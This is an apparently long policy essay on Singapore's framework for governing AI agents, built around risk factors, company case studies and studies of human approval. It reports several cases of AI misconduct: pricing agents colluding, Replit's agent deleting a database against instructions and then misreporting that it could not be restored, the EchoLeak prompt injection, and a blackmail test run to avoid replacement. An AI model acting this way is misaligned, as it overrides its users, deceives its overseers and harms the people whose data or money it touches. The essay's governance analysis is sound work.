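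Language models remove much of that obstacle because they come already trained. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had two agents built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, set prices against each other for 300 rounds, and the agents soon reached prices above the competitive level. The researchers compared two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. One warned the agent not to undermine its profitability, and the other reminded it that a lower price than its competitor's would usually sell more. Prices were higher with the warning about profitability. An employee could easily write that warning into an agent's instructions without intending to fix prices.

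These are simulations with few firms and stable demand, so they show that such agents can sustain high prices, but not how often they do so in practice. The results also matter for testing, because a company that tests its pricing agent alone, or against a fixed list of competitors' prices, would not see the problem.

### Three incidents from 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted his live database. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly told him that he could not restore them, but he later did. Beatrice Nolan reported the case for Fortune in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025).

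This fits two of IMDA's categories, unauthorised action and disruption to connected systems. An access control, unlike Lemkin's instruction, would have kept the agent out of the live database. The false report that followed does not clearly fit any of IMDA's categories, because a wrong statement is not an action on another system. But if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still save.

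The second case is similar to the wholesaler's. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's e-mails and files. An attacker needed only to send the worker an e-mail with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that e-mail to answer a question from the worker, the instructions could make it put confidential data in the web address of an image. The worker's software would then try to load the image, sending the data to the attacker without the worker clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

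If an attacker had used EchoLeak, a prompt injection would have led to a data breach, a sequence IMDA's account covers well. But the data would have left through the way the software displayed an answer, and a deployer who traced only the agent's tools would have missed this route.

IMDA's scheme handles the third case badly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers had got the model to cooperate by presenting the attacks as legitimate security tests. The victims suffered data breaches, but the agent was doing what its deployers wanted. IMDA's list describes what can go wrong for organisations that deploy agents in good faith, so it is of little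 help to a company defending itself against somebody else's agent.

### Models that pursue unintended goals

IMDA introduces the five outcomes as what can happen when agents "malfunction", and elsewhere discusses agents compromised by attackers. It says little about a third possibility, that a capable model effectively pursues a goal nobody intended. Version 1.5 does not mention deception or scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. The term "semantic misalignment" refers to a misunderstanding rather than to hidden aims. The passage on conflict concerns agents whose owners gave them different goals, and the one on collusion concerns behaviour that emerges between agents.

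GovTech's framework goes somewhat further. Khoo and colleagues include misalignment among the reasons an agent may fail, and their draft register has an entry for an agent that deliberately delegates tasks to other agents to get around controls or obscure who is responsible. IMDA lists the GovTech framework as further reading, so a diligent deployer would come across the idea.

There is a case for leaving out deception by models. Reid and colleagues openly made the same choice, arguing that most risks to organisations at the time came from unreliable models and few from deceptive ones. Those priorities are probably still right for a company whose agent pays invoices, since misread e-mails are common. But Reid and colleagues based their argument on the state of models in mid-2025, and they warned that practitioners should follow research on deception as models became more capable.

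Experiments had already produced the behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's e-mail account. The e-mails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and it reported no such behaviour in real use, so the figure does not measure how often a deployed agent would do this. Still, no attacker was involved, and the result is hard to attribute to a misunderstanding because the models' written reasoning often acknowledged that blackmail was wrong before they went ahead.

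Only some of IMDA's safeguards would work against such a model. IMDA suggests prompting an agent to check its plan against the user's instructions, and logging its reasoning so that the user can verify it. Both help with honest mistakes, but they are weaker if the model's account of its plan is misleading, and IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The wholesaler's S$5,000 limit would still hold, because the payment system enforces it regardless of what the agent writes.

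## An IT help desk and a private bank: limiting what an agent may do

Before setting a limit like the wholesaler's S$5,000, a deployer has to decide whether to use an agent for the task at all. IMDA asks deployers to weigh the risk against the benefit, and warns that software with fixed steps may suit some tasks better.

As in the 2020 framework, risk depends on both impact and likelihood, so a rare failure can matter more than a common one. Suppose a help desk agent gets one password reset in 100 wrong, and each error costs $50. It also gets one software release in 1,000 wrong, and each of those errors costs $100,000. The average loss is 50 cents per reset and $100 per release.

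IMDA lists five factors that affect impact and five that affect likelihood, and two of its case studies help to explain them. Dayos, which sells business automation software, uses an agent to handle its own employees' IT requests. Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, uses several agents to draft memos on how clients acquired their wealth. Neither case study goes through the factors one by one, but the companies' descriptions allow a rough reading:

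| Factor | What raises the risk | Dayos's help desk agent | Bank of Singapore's memo system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | | |
| Domain | Errors are costly, or critical processes depend on the agent | Internal IT, where many mistakes only inconvenience staff | Checks against money laundering |
| Sensitive data | The agent sees personal or confidential data, especially if it keeps them in memory | Staff accounts and business systems | Clients' tax, property and income records |
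| External systems | The agent can leak data to other parties' systems or overload them | Connections between business applications | Runs on the bank's private cloud |
| Scope of actions | The agent can change data as well as read them, or has many tools | Resets passwords, and makes some other changes after approval | Reads documents and writes a draft |
| Reversibility | Nobody can easily undo its actions | Depends on the ticket | Staff can correct a draft |
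| **Likelihood** | | | |
| Autonomy | The agent plans its own steps | Depends on the ticket | Follows a predefined workflow |
| Task complexity | The task has many steps or needs subtle analysis | Ranges from simple resets to long diagnoses | Combines hundreds of pages of evidence |
| External exposure | The agent reads untrusted material | Requests come from staff | Documents come from clients |
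| Outside supplier | The deployer cannot fully see or control the agent | Dayos built it | The bank and OCBC built it |
| System complexity | Several agents interact | One agent with different methods | Separate agents extract, draft and check |

IMDA added the last two factors in version 1.5. The two systems have nearly opposite profiles. The memo system handles very sensitive data from outside the bank but can do little with them, while the help desk agent gets most of its input from colleagues but can change live systems.

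### Three tickets at Dayos

Dayos replaced ServiceNow, a widely used product for managing IT requests, with an agent built on its own platform, Hero. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, Dayos first assessed how bad a mistake would be for each type of ticket, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the ticket types into three tiers, which determine what the agent may do.

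Suppose an employee forgets her password. This is a Tier 1 ticket, one of the low-severity, fully reversible tickets that make up 60 per cent of the total. If the agent resets the wrong account, someone can reset it again. The agent proposes a reset, the employee confirms it, and the agent closes the ticket without involving an engineer. It records why it classified the ticket as it did and how confident it was, and a reviewer audits a sample of these records biweekly.

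The reset can be reversed, but that may not undo its consequences. If the request came from an impostor, a second reset would lock him out, but he could already have read the user's e-mails. The confirmation step would not stop him either, since he would be the one confirming. Help desks faced this kind of fraud long before AI, and the usual defence is to verify who is asking. Dayos does not describe that step in its case study.

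Next, suppose the payroll system stops sending data to the accounting system. Failed connections belong to Tier 2, which covers the 30 per cent of tickets that are moderately severe and partly reversible. The agent uses ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. It reads the logs, queries the connected systems and might find that an access key has expired. It then writes a diagnosis and proposes a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything is changed. The engineer no longer has to search the logs, but she now learns about the problem from the agent's summary and has to be willing to question it.

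Finally, an employee asks for permission to change live payroll records. Permission changes like this are Tier 3 tickets, as are security changes and releases of software into live use. Tier 3 tickets make up the remaining 10 per cent, and the agent leaves them to people. Dayos says it may automate some of them once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective.

The tiers work only if requests are sorted correctly, and the boundary between them is not entirely clear. Dayos puts "access requests" in Tier 1 and "permission modifications" in Tier 3, yet giving someone access to a folder usually means modifying a permission. Dayos may well have a more precise rule, but the agent still reads the tickets and judges how urgent and complex they are. If it misreads a request, it could move it from Tier 3, where the agent does nothing, to Tier 1, where no engineer is involved.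 An employee could also word a request to make it sound routine.

The scheme is therefore much safer if the agent technically cannot change sensitive permissions. In a press release carried by CIO Dive (2026), Dayos said that Hero blocks unauthorised tool calls regardless of the agent's reasoning. If the block covers permission changes, a misclassified ticket would not lead to an unauthorised change.

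Dayos reports that the changeover took 45 days and cut its yearly licence costs by $121,000. Neither figure measures how well the agent works, and the case study gives no rate of wrong fixes or misrouted tickets. The 60, 30 and 10 per cent figures describe the mix of requests, not the agent's success with them. The saving excludes the price of the replacement, Hero, which Dayos makes itself. According to CIO Dive, Hero's starter version costs $60,000 a year, so a customer replacing an identical licence would save about half as much. Dayos has a commercial interest in the case study, and its press release presents the framework as a procurement checklist that many rival products would fail.

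### The bank's memo system

To detect money laundering, banks check where wealthy clients' money came from. At Bank of Singapore, relationship managers, who look after individual clients, read hundreds of pages of tax notices, payslips, company filings and property valuations and then wrote a report. Bank of Singapore (2025) says that its Source of Wealth Assistant cut the writing time from ten days to one hour.

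The manager collects and uploads the documents. The system extracts the relevant information, compares it with benchmarks such as salaries and company revenues, and drafts the memo. For example, if a client says he saved S$5 million in ten years from an annual salary of S$200,000, the comparison should expose the problem, because he would have earned only S$2 million in that time.

The case study describes three restrictions:

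- **Narrow tasks:** each agent does a limited job, such as extracting information, drafting or checking, and none handles the whole process.
- **No self-started action:** agents run only when a predefined workflow triggers them.
- **No decision authority:** staff review the work at critical points, including after the system has assessed the income documents, and people decide whether to accept the client.

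A false figure would therefore have to get past the relationship manager and then an internal review team. The Straits Times (2025) reported that OCBC also has a central system that checks its AI models for accuracy and hallucinations.

An agent that can't make a decision can still influence it. If its draft leaves out a suspicious loan, the reviewers may approve a client they would otherwise have questioned. A manager who spent ten days on the documents probably knew them better than one who checks a finished draft. Bank of Singapore says accuracy has improved substantially, but gives no error rates from before or after the change.

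In July 2026 the parent bank described the tool's autonomy differently, saying that the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks", such as extracting information and prompting follow-ups when something is missing (OCBC, 2026). This can be consistent with the case study if a workflow starts the process and the agent then starts the individual steps. But someone scoring the tool's autonomy from the press release would probably score it higher than someone using the case study.

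OCBC made that statement at the launch of HELIOS, a broader platform of agents. HELIOS gathers information about prospective customers and maps their networks before a relationship manager approaches them. It also suggests promising leads, and OCBC plans to use it to monitor existing customers. The bank says staff still make the decisions. Even so, HELIOS needs its own risk assessment. It supports more processes than the memo tool, which IMDA treats as a factor in impact, and a system that gathers its own information may process more untrusted material than one that reads uploaded files.

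### Limits on tools, autonomy and area of impact

Once a deployer has chosen a task, IMDA recommends limiting the agent in three ways. The first is to restrict its tools and data to the minimum the task requires, for instance by keeping a help desk agent separate from the HR agent that can access salaries. CNA (2026) reported in *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* that the authorities gave users of personal agents similar advice in November, warning them not to allow an agent the "same broad access" as a human assistant.

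The second is to limit autonomy by making the agent follow a fixed procedure. A memo agent might have to extract each source of income, compare it with a benchmark, list missing evidence and only then write, so it could not skip the comparison for a client who seemed respectable. IMDA points to Grab, which built a framework for agents around such procedures. But a fixed procedure works badly in unforeseen cases, such as a client who made a fortune from one painting, and a company that can specify every step in advance may not need an agent.

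An agent will sometimes fail anyway, so the deployer should limit its area of impact. The deployer needs a way to take the agent offline quickly and should run risky work, such as executing code, in a sandbox.

The drug maker MSD applies the same idea to agents that come with software it buys. By default, such an agent may act only within its vendor's products. For instance, an agent in a sales application could update sales records but could not access a separate system for clinical documents. MSD reasons that vendors test agents inside their own products but may not have tested them across other companies' systems. It also sorts agents into five levels of agency. Those at the lowest levels get a quick review, while those at the highest levels have to wait until MSD has installed software that enforces its policies as the agents run.

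For all three kinds of limit, IMDA prefers controls enforced by the surrounding system to instructions that the model might not follow. A deployer that has to rely on a weaker limit should add monitoring or human review.

### Residual risk

Some risk remains after a deployer has applied its limits, and IMDA asks organisations to decide whether this residual risk is tolerable. Khoo and colleagues explain that safeguards have weaknesses. For example, a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one. If the residual risk is too high, they advise adding measures until it is acceptable.

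Suppose the bank's system omits an important fact from 2 per cent of its drafts. If the manager catches 80 per cent of these omissions and the review team catches 80 per cent of the rest, one memo in 1,250 is still defective. If the review team relies on the draft and finds nothing that the manager missed, the figure is one in 250. The bank could use better testing to learn which figure is closer to the truth, but testing can't settle whether either is acceptable, and IMDA leaves that decision to the bank.

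### How two firms can score the same agent differently

IMDA gives no scale or weights for its factors, and no score above which a company should not deploy. Two firms could therefore agree on every fact about the memo system and still disagree about its risk. Suppose both rate its impact at five out of five, because of the client data, and its likelihood of failure at one out of five, because people check every draft. The first firm multiplies the scores, gets 5 out of 25 and calls the risk low. The second treats any system with a five on either factor as high-risk.

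Both approaches have counterparts in published methods. Under the thresholds Khoo and colleagues used for their research agent, the bank could set this risk aside because its likelihood score is too low. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from one to three on twelve dimensions, and a single three puts an agent in the top tier. Its example of a decision support system averages 1.42, below the line of 1.5 between low and medium risk, but is placed in the top tier because such systems may handle regulated data. Controls for that tier include validation by an outside party and possibly board approval.

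The memo system would look more ordinary on the scale in *Recursive Governance* (2026). A system that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker scores five out of ten for impact, and one that needs approval for every action gets the lowest score for autonomy.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and proposes a mathematical threshold for when measures like IMDA's are enough. The threshold applies where people and agents influence one another in loops. The theory treats one-way processes as governable no matter how autonomous the agent is. A draft that simply passes to a reviewer would count as a one-way process, so the theory would not help the bank decide how many defective memos to accept.

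A published scale does not guarantee consistent scores either. Liu and colleagues reserve an authority score of three for agents with full authority to execute transactions, but they give their example of a purchasing and payment agent a one, the score for systems that only read or advise. That agent ends up in the medium tier, below the decision support system, which cannot make payments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

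In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two human assessors used the same guide to score 30 security controls from zero to three. They agreed exactly on 18 and differed by one level on 11. Most disagreements arose where documents described a safeguard but there was no inspectable evidence that it was in force.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement when three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written answers about mental health, despite sharing a rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.4 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they held different views of good care and had not simply made mistakes.

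Although neither experiment tested IMDA's factors, together they suggest that a common scale could cover those an assessor can check, such as whether an agent's permissions let it write to a database. A common scale may not work for how much error a bank should tolerate, because that is partly a question of values on which careful experts may never agree.

### Who should decide what is tolerable

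The best reason to leave the decision to deployers is that the same failure can do very different amounts of harm. Khoo and colleagues note that a hallucination may be tolerable in marketing copy but not in legal work, and that a small manufacturer and a multinational bank face different consequences. A single threshold would be too strict for some deployers and too loose for others. Liu and colleagues accept that their own rule might discourage useful products, and mention a voice technology with high-risk features that Britain's National Health Service still adopted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also leaves deployers to choose an autonomy level that suits the setting.

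A deployer gets the benefits of an agent, while other people may bear the harm. At Dayos, the company and its staff would suffer from most of the agent's mistakes, so the company has good reason to be careful. A private bank could expose its clients' data or fail to detect the proceeds of crime, but neither the clients nor the victims of those crimes have a say in how much risk the bank accepts. A company in a hurry could also choose how much autonomy to give an agent and then find scores to justify that choice. Without a common scale, an outsider would struggle to show that the company was wrong.

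Rajah & Tann Asia, whose technology head contributed to version 1.5, suggests that companies use the case studies as benchmarks. Companies can copy Dayos's three questions or the bank's restrictions, but without error rates they cannot tell how much risk either company accepted. Outside testing would help. In October IMDA announced a scheme to accredit AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). An accredited firm could measure how often the memo system leaves something out, though the bank would still decide what rate is acceptable.

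The government is studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), so it may eventually have to define high risk itself. A full scoring system would probably make value judgements look more precise than they are. A few fixed triggers would be easier to defend. For instance, IMDA could recommend an independent review of any agent that can irreversibly change outsiders' money or data, whatever its other scores. An assessor could check most of this condition from the agent's permissions, and deployers would keep their discretion over everything else.

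## A coding assistant and a recruitment platform: human approval and responsibility

Bank of Singapore relies on its staff to catch errors in the memos its agents draft. IMDA warns that such checks weaken over time because of fatigue and automation bias. It therefore advises deployers to ask for approval only at chosen checkpoints, to make each request easy to judge, and to audit the people who approve or reject them.

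### Where an agent should stop

IMDA lists four kinds of action that may need a checkpoint:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment.
- **Atypical actions**, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
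- **User-defined actions**, which reflect one person's appetite for risk. A shopper might want to approve any purchase above $100.

A deployer can list the high-stakes and irreversible actions before launch and make the software stop at each one. Atypical actions are harder, because a monitoring system has to detect them as they happen, and any it misses never go to a person for approval.

When people can define their own checkpoints, many use them to postpone the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task. One group approved or denied every action. Another set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" 81 per cent of the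 time, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The group that judged every action approved only 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result supports IMDA's arrangement, in which users' checkpoints add to the organisation's rather than replace them.

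### What an approval request should contain

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs, with useful information such as the action's risk or a confidence score. The response options should suit the decision: a person can approve or reject access to a database, but may do better to edit an agent's plan than to reject it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason before the person approves or rejects.

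Requiring a written reason for approvals as well as rejections matters because, if only rejections needed one, a tired reviewer would have a motive to approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

A short approval request can also leave out the fact the approver most needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into its report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. Because the auditor is an approved recipient, the request looks harmless to anyone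 who does not know that the report contains the raw rows.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
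| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the summary told reviewers that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The experiment gives good support for showing reviewers more of the relevant facts, but weaker support for the summary itself, because the difference between the last two rows of the table could be due to chance. The shortest request did worst, so deployers should not take IMDA's advice on brevity too far. Even with the best request, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

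### Tencent's CodeBuddy

CodeBuddy is a coding agent that Tencent Cloud developed and that Tencent's own engineers use. It can plan, write, test and deploy code. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, its default settings depend on the type of action:

| Action | Default | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | No approval | Not applicable |
| Editing files | Approval | The current session |
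| Running a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system | Approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetching something from the network | Approval | No duration given |
| Using an outside tool through MCP | Set by "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules, with a trust check when a new server first connects | Set by the rules |

If an engineer asks CodeBuddy to repair a login page, it would read the code without requesting her approval. It would ask before editing a file, and ask again in her next session. If she approves the command that runs the tests, CodeBuddy need not ask about that command again.

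These durations do not match the risks very well. Approval for a shell command is permanent, even though the command can delete files or send data elsewhere. Approval for edits, which engineers can usually undo with version control, expires with the session. Tencent probably made command approvals permanent because engineers run the same commands all day. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

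CodeBuddy's monitoring can flag a command that does more than the engineer pre-approved, and ask again. For example, the engineer may have pre-approved a command that downloads documentation from a certain address, and a later command may download the same page but also write an unexpected file. A change in what a command does is harder to catch when its wording stays the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains. An agent with permission to edit files could change the script first.

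CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In Tencent's example, CodeBuddy explains a database backup command by telling the engineer that it will compress the backup, save it in a certain folder and leave the original unchanged.

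This is much easier to judge than the command, but it calls the backup a "read-only operation", which is true only of the original database. The command writes a second full copy of the data to a folder, and a careful reviewer would want to know who can open it. If the agent writes its own explanations, an attacker who has hijacked the agent could make them misleading. To avoid this, Hossain and colleagues drew their summaries from a separate record of what the agent had done.

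Organisations can change CodeBuddy's defaults for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for a prototype and stricter ones for a project with access to passwords or live systems. Tencent gives no figures for how often engineers reject a request or how many dangerous commands get through.

### X0PA's recruitment checkpoints

X0PA sells recruitment software whose agents score, rank and interview job candidates. People decide at the important stages, including the shortlist and the final selection. Recruiters see a matching score and the reasons for each ranking, and can override the agent. X0PA also trains recruiters to recognise the agents' likely mistakes, such as misreading an unusual career path or missing something in how a candidate communicates during an interview.

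Like the bank's draft memos, X0PA's rankings can influence the people who decide. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who received recommendations from a racially biased AI system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, whereas people without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The participants had the final say, as X0PA's customers do. The experiment shows that a human checkpoint may not remove a bias, though it is not evidence that X0PA's rankings are biased. X0PA may also use recruiters' feedback to refine the system, and feedback from recruiters who usually follow the ranking would tend to confirm it.

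One remedy is for recruiters to assess some candidates before they see the score. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends this order and cites research in which it reduced over-reliance. However, it takes recruiters longer, and most customers hope to save time.

### Four roles at PwC Singapore

A checkpoint also needs someone with a clear duty to use it. IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, cybersecurity teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. PwC Singapore divides the duties for its report-drafting agents a little differently:

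- **The use case owner** confirms that the tool meets a real business need. The owner is accountable for its responsible use and has to make sure that human oversight is in place.
- **The Technology Risk Management Team** helps to assess the risks and advises on controls, such as who can use which data.
- **The AI Factory**, PwC's development team, builds and maintains the application. It also watches for changes to the underlying model.
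- **End users and subject specialists** check, correct and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

If a model update caused drafts to cite a repealed tax rule, the AI Factory would be responsible for managing the update and the specialist for catching the error. If specialists had no time to check drafts properly, the owner would have to give them more time or stop using the tool.

The specialist is the last person to see the report and so the easiest to blame. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that reviewers need enough time and the authority to decide freely. If they lack either, the company has made them responsible for errors they cannot prevent.

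### From model developer to end user

Responsibility is harder to divide when several companies are involved. IMDA's value chain has six roles, which a clinic with an appointment agent can illustrate:

- A **model developer** trains the language model.
- A **platform provider** offers the software on which others build agents.
- A **tooling provider** supplies a connection to the clinic's calendar.
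- A **system provider** builds the appointment agent and sells it.
- The **deployer** is the clinic.
- The **end users** are its patients and receptionists.

One company can have several roles. Tencent, for example, both built CodeBuddy and deploys it. In version 1.5, IMDA separated platform providers from system providers, which makes it clearer that the company selling an agent may not control the platform it runs on.

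IMDA holds the clinic accountable for how it uses the agent, whoever built it, though legal liability is a separate matter. IMDA advises deployers to cover security, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts. The clinic's contract could specify how quickly the vendor must report a breach, what happens if the agent books too many wrong appointments, and whether the vendor may keep patients' messages.

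The clinic also needs to be able to see what the agent does. IMDA recommends asking vendors to disclose their agents' abilities and how they handle data, and looking for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent, access keys with limited powers and logs of tool calls. A small clinic may have little power to negotiate with a large vendor. If it can't get these terms, IMDA advises considering another product or narrowing the agent's task, for instance by keeping it away from medical records.

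### How well people review

Recent experiments suggest that people often approve things they should reject. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a test with 1,053 paid professional testers of Claude Code, which traditionally asks for approval before running commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 13.6 per cent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

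Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not protecting their own work, which may matter a great deal. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without, and all four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

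However, expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. This supports IMDA's advice to choose reviewers who know the subject, but it also shows that experts can still make many errors.

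Reviewers may not know when they are doing badly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. The code passed the checks provided, although the researchers had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five in 79 per cent of cases.

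An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The groups are small, but the results are consistent with what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, while 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

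Bad requests are even harder to catch when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises work by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets in images. People missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. If approval works similarly, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's bad requests as the agent becomes more reliable. The company could still be better off, because fewer bad requests might get through in total. Out of 1,000 requests, missing 7 per cent of 500 bad ones lets 35 through, while missing 30 per cent of ten lets three through.

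### Override rate and response time

IMDA suggests detecting weak oversight by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean reviewers are approving automatically, and a short response time may mean they are tired or too trusting. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm.

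Suppose two reviewers, Mei and Arun, each handle 1,000 requests. Mei receives ten bad requests and rejects two, while Arun receives two and rejects both. Neither rejects a good request, so both have an override rate of 0.2 per cent, even though Mei approved eight bad requests and Arun approved none.

The override rate fails here because it combines the reviewer's performance with the agent's:

override rate = (bad requests caught + good requests rejected) ÷ all requests

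catch rate = bad requests caught ÷ all bad requests

Mei's catch rate is 20 per cent and Arun's is 100 per cent. In practice, the company would not know either figure, because nobody has counted the bad requests that went through. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests, but this figure has the same problem, since most of the requests may have been safe. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that a high override rate does not prove good oversight either. The reviewer may be rejecting good requests, or the agent may perform poorly.

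The company could compare how well Mei and Arun review requests by planting bad ones in both queues, as Anthropic did in its experiment. It would make sure that the planted requests could not run even if someone approved them. With 20 planted requests each, Mei would catch about four if she performed as before. The test would also show whether Arun is as good as he looks, because a reviewer who catches only half of all bad requests would still catch two out of two a quarter of the time, but would almost never catch 20 out of 20.

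The planted requests should resemble real failures. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time AI saves, warns that planted errors can exaggerate how many errors a reviewer detects. The company also has to count rejections of good requests, because someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the planted ones.

A second check is to have an expert re-examine some of the approved requests. This finds real mistakes, but it is slow when they are rare. If the expert examined 100 of Mei's 998 approvals at random, the sample would have a 57 per cent chance of including at least one of her eight mistakes.

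Planted tests measure vigilance better than they improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted tests did not improve detection compared with having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones. The bursts also caused more false alarms. A company that wants its reviewers to improve should probably tell them how they did on the tests, and should expect them to reject more good requests.

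Response time is also ambiguous. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the fastest group approved the most unsafe requests, but people who saw the consequence summary were faster and somewhat more accurate than people who read the full log. A fall in response time might therefore mean that the company has improved its requests. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But repairing a defect also takes time, which may account for some of the difference.

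Very short approval times are the most informative. Someone who approves a 30-line command in two seconds cannot have read it. A two-minute approval is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have been reading or doing something else. Comparing reviewers with their own usual times on similar requests is also fairer than comparing them with a general average.

### When agents outnumber reviewers

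Code Partners' *When AI Starts Acting*, a commentary that otherwise praises the framework, objects that human approval cannot keep up. It argues that if a company has a thousand agents performing small tasks every minute, requiring approval for each task would destroy the financial benefit. The arithmetic supports this, as it does for Grab's trip allocations. If each agent takes one action a minute and each review takes 33 seconds, the company would need about 550 people reviewing at all times.

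IMDA does not ask for this, since it accepts that continuous oversight is impractical at scale. If only one action in 100 reached a checkpoint, five or six people could keep up. Many companies may find oversight easier than this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But agents can now work for hours on one task, and the number of approvals still grows with the number of agents.

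Between checkpoints, IMDA relies on limits to what agents can do and on automated monitoring, including agents that watch other agents. It also recommends denying an action by default if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. This rule is valuable because a shortage of reviewers then delays work without letting unsafe actions through. The delays will also make it unpopular, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that companies will remove approval steps that become bottlenecks.

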